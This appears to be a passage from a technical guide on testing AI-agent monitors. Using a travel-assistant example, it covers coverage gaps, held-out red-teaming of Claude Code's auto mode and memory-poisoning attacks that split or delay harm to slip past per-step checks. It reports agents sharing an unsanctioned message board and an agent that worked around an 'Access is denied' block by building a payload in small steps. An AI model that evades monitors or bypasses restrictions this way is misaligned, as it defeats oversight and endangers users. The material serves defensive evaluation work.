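A monitor can also store its verdicts and reuse them. The reranker in Bhowmik's study judged 7,650 retrieved memories, but the agents had stored only 3,388 in total, so it judged many repeatedly. Because the verdict didn't depend on the question, the runtime could have saved it after the first check. That would have avoided at least 56 per cent of the calls and cut the token overhead from 3.0 to about 1.3 per cent.

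Stored verdicts can become outdated if circumstances change after the check, a weakness Saltzer and Schroeder warned about. The runtime should discard a verdict whenever someone changes the memory, the guard model or the model's instructions. Bhowmik suggests improving the reranker by showing it the question and the original turn for context, but the runtime could not then reuse a verdict for other questions.

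### Keeping the monitor up to date

Training a small guard model can take little computing time. StepGuard's training took about two hours on four H200 processors. Producing good examples was harder. Zheng and colleagues checked the examples they generated for errors and realism, and in one large batch they kept only 31 per cent of the groups. A travel company would also have to collect examples from its own booking tools and repeat the work when those tools changed.

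Monitors that learn from normal behaviour need regular retraining for the same reason. Sequeira and Iqbal expect companies to update Agent-Sentry with newly recorded runs as the agent's work changes. Someone has to check that these runs are harmless, or the monitor could learn to treat an undetected attack as normal.

Written rules need no training data, but they can become outdated too. Progent, a system that limits tool calls through written policies, allowed 93.7 per cent of harmless runs on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, but only 69.2 per cent on Sequeira and Iqbal's larger and more varied set of tasks. Updating the rules more often would not have solved every case, because one email address was a legitimate recipient in some tasks and the attacker's target in others. A list of permitted addresses would either block the legitimate emails or allow the attacker's.

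The model behind a monitor can also change even if the company does nothing. Bhowmik used a hosted model with no fixed version, and the way it extracted memories changed during the project. A company in that position should keep a set of harmless tasks and rerun it regularly and after every change to the agent, the guard or the rules.

For the travel assistant, much of the upkeep would go into the supplier table. If the travel team takes three days to add a new hotel, the payment rule will block every legitimate payment to that hotel during those days, no matter how fast the check runs.

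## Finding what the monitor misses

The travel assistant's monitor keeps a log of the payments it refused and the notes it held. Harmful items that got through either look like harmless ones in that log or don't appear in it. To find them, the company has to test for three gaps.

| Gap | Example | Test | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A path has no monitor | A script pays through the bank directly and bypasses the tool gateway | Trace planted markers along every path | Add a monitor or close the path |
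| The monitor doesn't recognise a harm | The text screen takes the sentence about the approved supplier for ordinary news | Try harmful cases that the monitor's developers have never seen | Give the monitor better rules, training or information |
| The harm appears only over several steps or sessions | Three harmless-looking notes together lead to a payment to the wrong firm | Run the agent for many sessions and look for delayed effects | Check items together and keep records between sessions |

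A repair for one gap rarely helps with another. For example, retraining the text screen does nothing about the script.

### Tracing markers along the paths

The inventory of paths lists where text should travel. To find out where it actually goes, testers can plant a marker, a unique and harmless string, in each source. The sources might include a test web page, a test email and a file imported by the rule file. The testers then give the assistant ordinary tasks and search for the markers in the captured requests to the model provider, the memory database, the tool servers' logs and the outgoing network traffic. These records must not come from the monitor, because the testers will next compare them with the monitor's log.

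The results might look like this:

| Marker planted in | Found in | In the monitor's log? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | Model's input | Yes | The path has a working monitor |
| Web page | Memory database | No | The write check doesn't cover notes made during compaction |
| Imported rule file | Model's input | No | Nothing checks imported files |
| Email | Nowhere | No | The assistant may not have opened the email |

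The last row doesn't show that the path is safe, so the testers have to repeat the task until the assistant reads the email.

Random strings often disappear when a model writes a summary. A made-up fact, such as a fictitious hotel with check-in at 4.17 pm, is more likely to survive rewording. It also helps testers check encrypted items, which they can't search. If they remove every readable copy of the fact and the assistant can still give the check-in time, an encrypted item or something stored by the provider must have carried it.

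To test outgoing paths, the testers can have the assistant try to send a marker through each tool to a server the company controls. They should also test side effects such as address lookups and image loading, which attackers have used to get data out.

Agents can also create paths that don't appear in any inventory. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had shared an unsanctioned message board. This gives the travel company a reason to search for each agent's markers in the inputs of all the others.

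A marker test covers only the paths that the agent used during the test. The company can also compare the monitor's log with an independent record of what happened. If the bank statement lists 212 payments and the gateway approved 209, the company knows that three payments bypassed the gateway, even before it finds out how.

### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of what its monitoring covers. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the company monitors the coding agents its staff use, some of which can access internal systems and the code behind safeguards. In standard deployments, the monitor receives the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and their results. GPT-5.4 Thinking checks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or company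 rules, and sends suspicious cases to people.

OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of runs in five months. Less than 0.1 per cent of traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, mostly in custom or local set-ups. That small share could still be many runs, since 0.1 per cent of 20 million is 20,000.

The monitor doesn't block actions. It reviews each session within 30 minutes after the session ends, so a harmful command ten minutes into a three-hour session could go unreviewed for up to three hours and 20 minutes. OpenAI says a shorter delay would improve security and might eventually allow actions to be checked before they run.

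About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. No real conversation reached the highest level, which is for behaviour such as coherent scheming. This is reassuring only to the extent that the monitor would detect such behaviour, and OpenAI says it can't yet measure with confidence how much the monitor misses in open-ended real traffic. The monitor got a perfect score in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI says the test was easier than real use in several ways.

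The monitor also flagged every case that employees reported separately. This is a useful check, but people mostly report what is easy to notice, and those cases are probably easy for a monitor to catch too. The check is also weaker if there were few reports. With ten, a monitor that misses a quarter of such cases would have about a 6 per cent chance of flagging them all.

### Why 99.9 per cent coverage can mislead

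A coverage figure describes traffic in general, while the company wants to know about harmful events. Let $u$ be the share of harmful events on unwatched paths and $m$ the share of the others that the monitor fails to recognise. The share missed in total is

$$M = u + (1-u)\,m$$

Suppose $m$ is 17 per cent, the rate at which an early version of Claude Code's classifier missed real overeager actions. This rate comes from a different system, so it is an illustration, not an estimate for OpenAI.

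| Harmful events on unwatched paths | Missed because nothing was watching | Missed because the monitor didn't recognise them | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 17.0% | 17.1% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 13.6% | 33.6% |

The monitor covers 99.9 per cent of traffic. If harmful events are spread evenly over all traffic, more than 99 per cent of the misses are events on watched paths that the monitor failed to recognise, so extending coverage would barely help. If a fifth of harmful events fall on the unwatched paths, the share of harmful events missed roughly doubles, to 34 per cent.

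In that second case, harmful events would have to be about 250 times as common in unmonitored traffic as in monitored traffic. Ordinary mistakes are unlikely to be that concentrated, even if custom set-ups are more error-prone. But an attacker who knows which set-ups have no monitor, or an agent that looks for a way around restrictions, could easily produce such a concentration.

The best repair depends on which case applies. Halving the monitor's miss rate would cut total misses from 17.1 to 8.6 per cent in the first case but only from 33.6 to 26.8 per cent in the second. Monitoring the unwatched paths as well would cut total misses in the second case to 17 per cent. To choose between these repairs, a company needs some evidence about the unwatched paths, which it could get by reading a few hundred old sessions by hand.

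### Harmful cases the monitor has never seen

To measure recognition, testers need harmful cases that had no influence on the monitor, and rewording old cases isn't enough. Aegis, for example, caught most injections hidden in tool results but refused none of 360 plain false memories, so testing it on more injections would not have revealed its main weakness. The travel company should therefore reserve whole kinds of harm for testing, such as false supplier claims or changed account numbers, and preferably have someone else write the cases.

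Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, did this for Claude Code's auto mode. According to Anthropic, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions during a two-week pilot. The attacks covered general failures, data leaks and threats to safety. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its environment. Apollo then tested the new version on a second set that Anthropic never had access to.

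On this held-out set, the new classifier caught about half of the attacks previously missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. That figure includes attacks Anthropic had worked on, so the held-out result is better evidence that the improvement extends to new attacks.

The 2 per cent matters more than it seems to, because most attacks were in the group that the old version caught. If the miss rate on the held-out set also started at 12 per cent, the new rate there would be

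$$0.5 \times 12\% + 0.02 \times 88\% \approx 7.8\%$$

and nearly a quarter of the remaining misses would be new ones. A company that retests only the cases it meant to fix won't find these. It should rerun all the old cases as well, and keep some unseen ones in reserve, because a held-out set stops being held out once developers use it to improve the monitor.

Anthropic warns against treating 7 per cent as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses. The real rate could be lower for an agent's honest mistakes and higher for an attacker who keeps adjusting to the classifier.

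### How to read a zero

Anthropic also commissioned a test from another company, Trajectory Labs, which wrote 72 prompt injection scenarios and ran each one ten times. Anthropic had no access to the scenarios. A successful attack would have caused serious harm outside the test, such as financial fraud or the loss of sensitive data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

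How much this establishes depends on what counts as one observation. As with the 15 harmless samples for Agent Memory Guard, a perfect score only sets an upper bound $p$ on the true rate. At 95 per cent confidence, it solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Counting every run gives $n = 720$ and a bound of about 0.4 per cent. But the ten runs of each scenario use the same planted text on the same task, so a model that resists it once will probably resist it again. Counting each scenario once gives $n = 72$ and a bound of about 4 per cent. This is the safer count if the company wants to know how the agent would handle a new attack. The extra runs are mainly useful for finding out whether a known attack works occasionally.

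Even the 4 per cent applies only to attacks of the same kind. Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than auto mode. Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that an outside researcher later reported a successful attack on auto mode, based on small samples. This doesn't contradict the zero result, because the 72 scenarios were not a random sample of everything an attacker might try.

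The zero also shows little about what the classifier added, because the models resisted almost every attack by themselves and left auto mode almost nothing to stop. With permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average, or about two times in 2,160 attempts if each of three models faced 720.

The attacks did work on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, where 19.03 per cent succeeded with full access and 5.83 per cent with OpenAI's automatic reviewer switched on. This comparison is more informative about monitoring because enough attacks succeeded without the reviewer to show its effect. The reviewer seems to have stopped about 70 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, although OpenAI has since released a new version.

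A company testing its own monitor should likewise run every case with the monitor switched off. If the agent refuses to pay the false supplier even then, the test measures the agent rather than the monitor. To test the monitor, the company can send it the harmful payment directly, as if the agent had been fooled.

### Harm that builds up

A monitor that judges each command separately can miss a harmful plan if every step looks acceptable, while one that reads the whole session can connect the steps. In one case from OpenAI's monitoring, an agent received an "Access is denied" message and tried several ways around the restriction. IT Brief UK reports that it split the construction of a payload into small steps, none obviously problematic, before it settled on an approach that complied.

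Memory lets the steps of an attack occur in different sessions. The 1,227 hand-checked cases of Gao and colleagues include single false records, split attacks (whose records are harmful only together) and dormant records (which have no effect until a particular task comes up). An example of a dormant record is an instruction to copy the month-end financial report to an outside address. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

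| Defence | One harmful record | Records harmful together | Dormant record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check when saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Language-model judge when saving | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Filter for unusual memories | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% |
| Consistency check, filter and source weighting combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

A company that tested the consistency check only on single harmful records would find that about 5 per cent of attacks succeeded, and might consider the check adequate. The other two kinds of attack succeeded roughly five to six times as often against the same check.

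Gao and colleagues call this a structural blind spot of checks made at the time of saving. The results support a slightly weaker claim, because the language-model judge stopped many dormant records when the agent tried to save them, although the combined defence, which also acts at retrieval, did best. An instruction to send financial reports to an unfamiliar address is suspicious before anyone acts on it. In a split attack on the travel assistant, one of the notes must contain the wrong account number, so comparing the notes with the supplier table would reveal it.

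Some attacks also fail by luck, because the search doesn't return all their pieces together. With checks at saving in place, 39 per cent of the split attacks got into memory but failed this way. When the search did return all the pieces, they took effect 83.6 per cent of the time. The company shouldn't credit the monitor with these failures, because a search that returns more memories could let many of the attacks succeed. The test should therefore record whether each attack failed at saving, at retrieval or at the final action.

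### Finding the memories responsible

When an attack does succeed, testers can find the memories responsible by removing them and running the task again. Gao and colleagues define the influence of memory $i$ as the difference between the original response $r$ and the response $r_{-i}$ without that memory. For a pair of memories, they calculate an interaction:

$$\Delta_i = d(r, r_{-i}), \qquad \Omega_{ij} = \Delta_i + \Delta_j - d(r, r_{-ij})$$

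Here $d$ measures how different two responses are, and $r_{-ij}$ is the response without either memory. Suppose one note calls a firm the approved supplier, another gives its account number, and the assistant needs both to pay the firm. If we set $d = 1$ when the payment is prevented, removing either note or both gives 1, so $\Omega = 1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. A positive value means the notes work together.

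The formula also shows a weakness in removing memories one at a time. If two notes each contain the whole false claim, the assistant still pays after losing either one. Both influences are 0, so a tester might clear both notes. Removing both prevents the payment, so $\Omega = 0 + 0 - 1 = -1$. For 15 retrieved memories, testing every pair takes 105 runs in addition to the 15 single removals, and it would still miss three copies of the same claim.

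To find dormant records, Gao and colleagues compare a memory's influence on the triggering task with its influence on an ordinary one. A large difference identifies a memory that matters only in special circumstances, but the tester has to know the trigger beforehand. *DriftGuard* (2026) aims to estimate the influence of retrieved memories while the agent is in use, which would let a company look for harmful effects without having to guess the triggers.

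### Long runs

A short test can end before a delayed attack takes effect. A study with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary examined 2,614 simulated attack runs on agents with memory, covering chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggers and slow drift. In an article in Stuff, one of the researchers says that attacks using triggers or slow drift could go undetected by checks of individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions.

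Some attacks also looked more dangerous at one stage and less so at the next before they developed, so a tester who stops as soon as the agent's behaviour returns to normal could stop too early. The article gives no detection rates, so the study is better evidence that such patterns exist than of how often a monitor would miss them.

*MemoryDojo* plants a single text and leaves all later requests and tool results unchanged, so any later effect has to come through memory. The travel company could do the same in its own long test. It would set up two copies of the assistant, each with a test version of the payment tool. One copy would read the strike page with the false supplier, the other would read a clean version, and both would then receive the same series of tasks.

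After each session, the testers record whether the false claim is in memory, whether a search returned it, whether it changed an action and whether the monitor raised an alarm. They need to repeat the test several times, because a language model can act differently on the same input. They should also move the test system's clock forward, so that notes expire and nightly reviews run as they would over five real weeks.

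The test must include the event that makes the false note relevant. If airlines cancel flights in 2 per cent of sessions, a random series of 20 sessions has only a 33 per cent chance of including a cancellation, and it takes about 150 sessions to reach 95 per cent. Scheduling a cancellation takes far fewer sessions. But scheduled events test only the triggers that someone thought of, so some runs should use long, ordinary sequences of work.

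The order of the agent's tool calls may reveal an attack that no single record does. Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, studied memory poisoning in agents that call a memory tool to look up where to send information. For an attack to succeed, the agent had to recall a stored fact before sending an email. A monitor can look for that sequence without judging whether the fact is true. The travel assistant also consults its notes before many legitimate messages and payments, so its monitor would need to look for a more specific sequence. The assistant's runtime also adds notes to the context automatically, so there may be no memory call to detect. The code that assembles the prompt would have to log each note it adds, and the monitor could then look for payments to a firm that appears in a recalled note but not in the supplier table.
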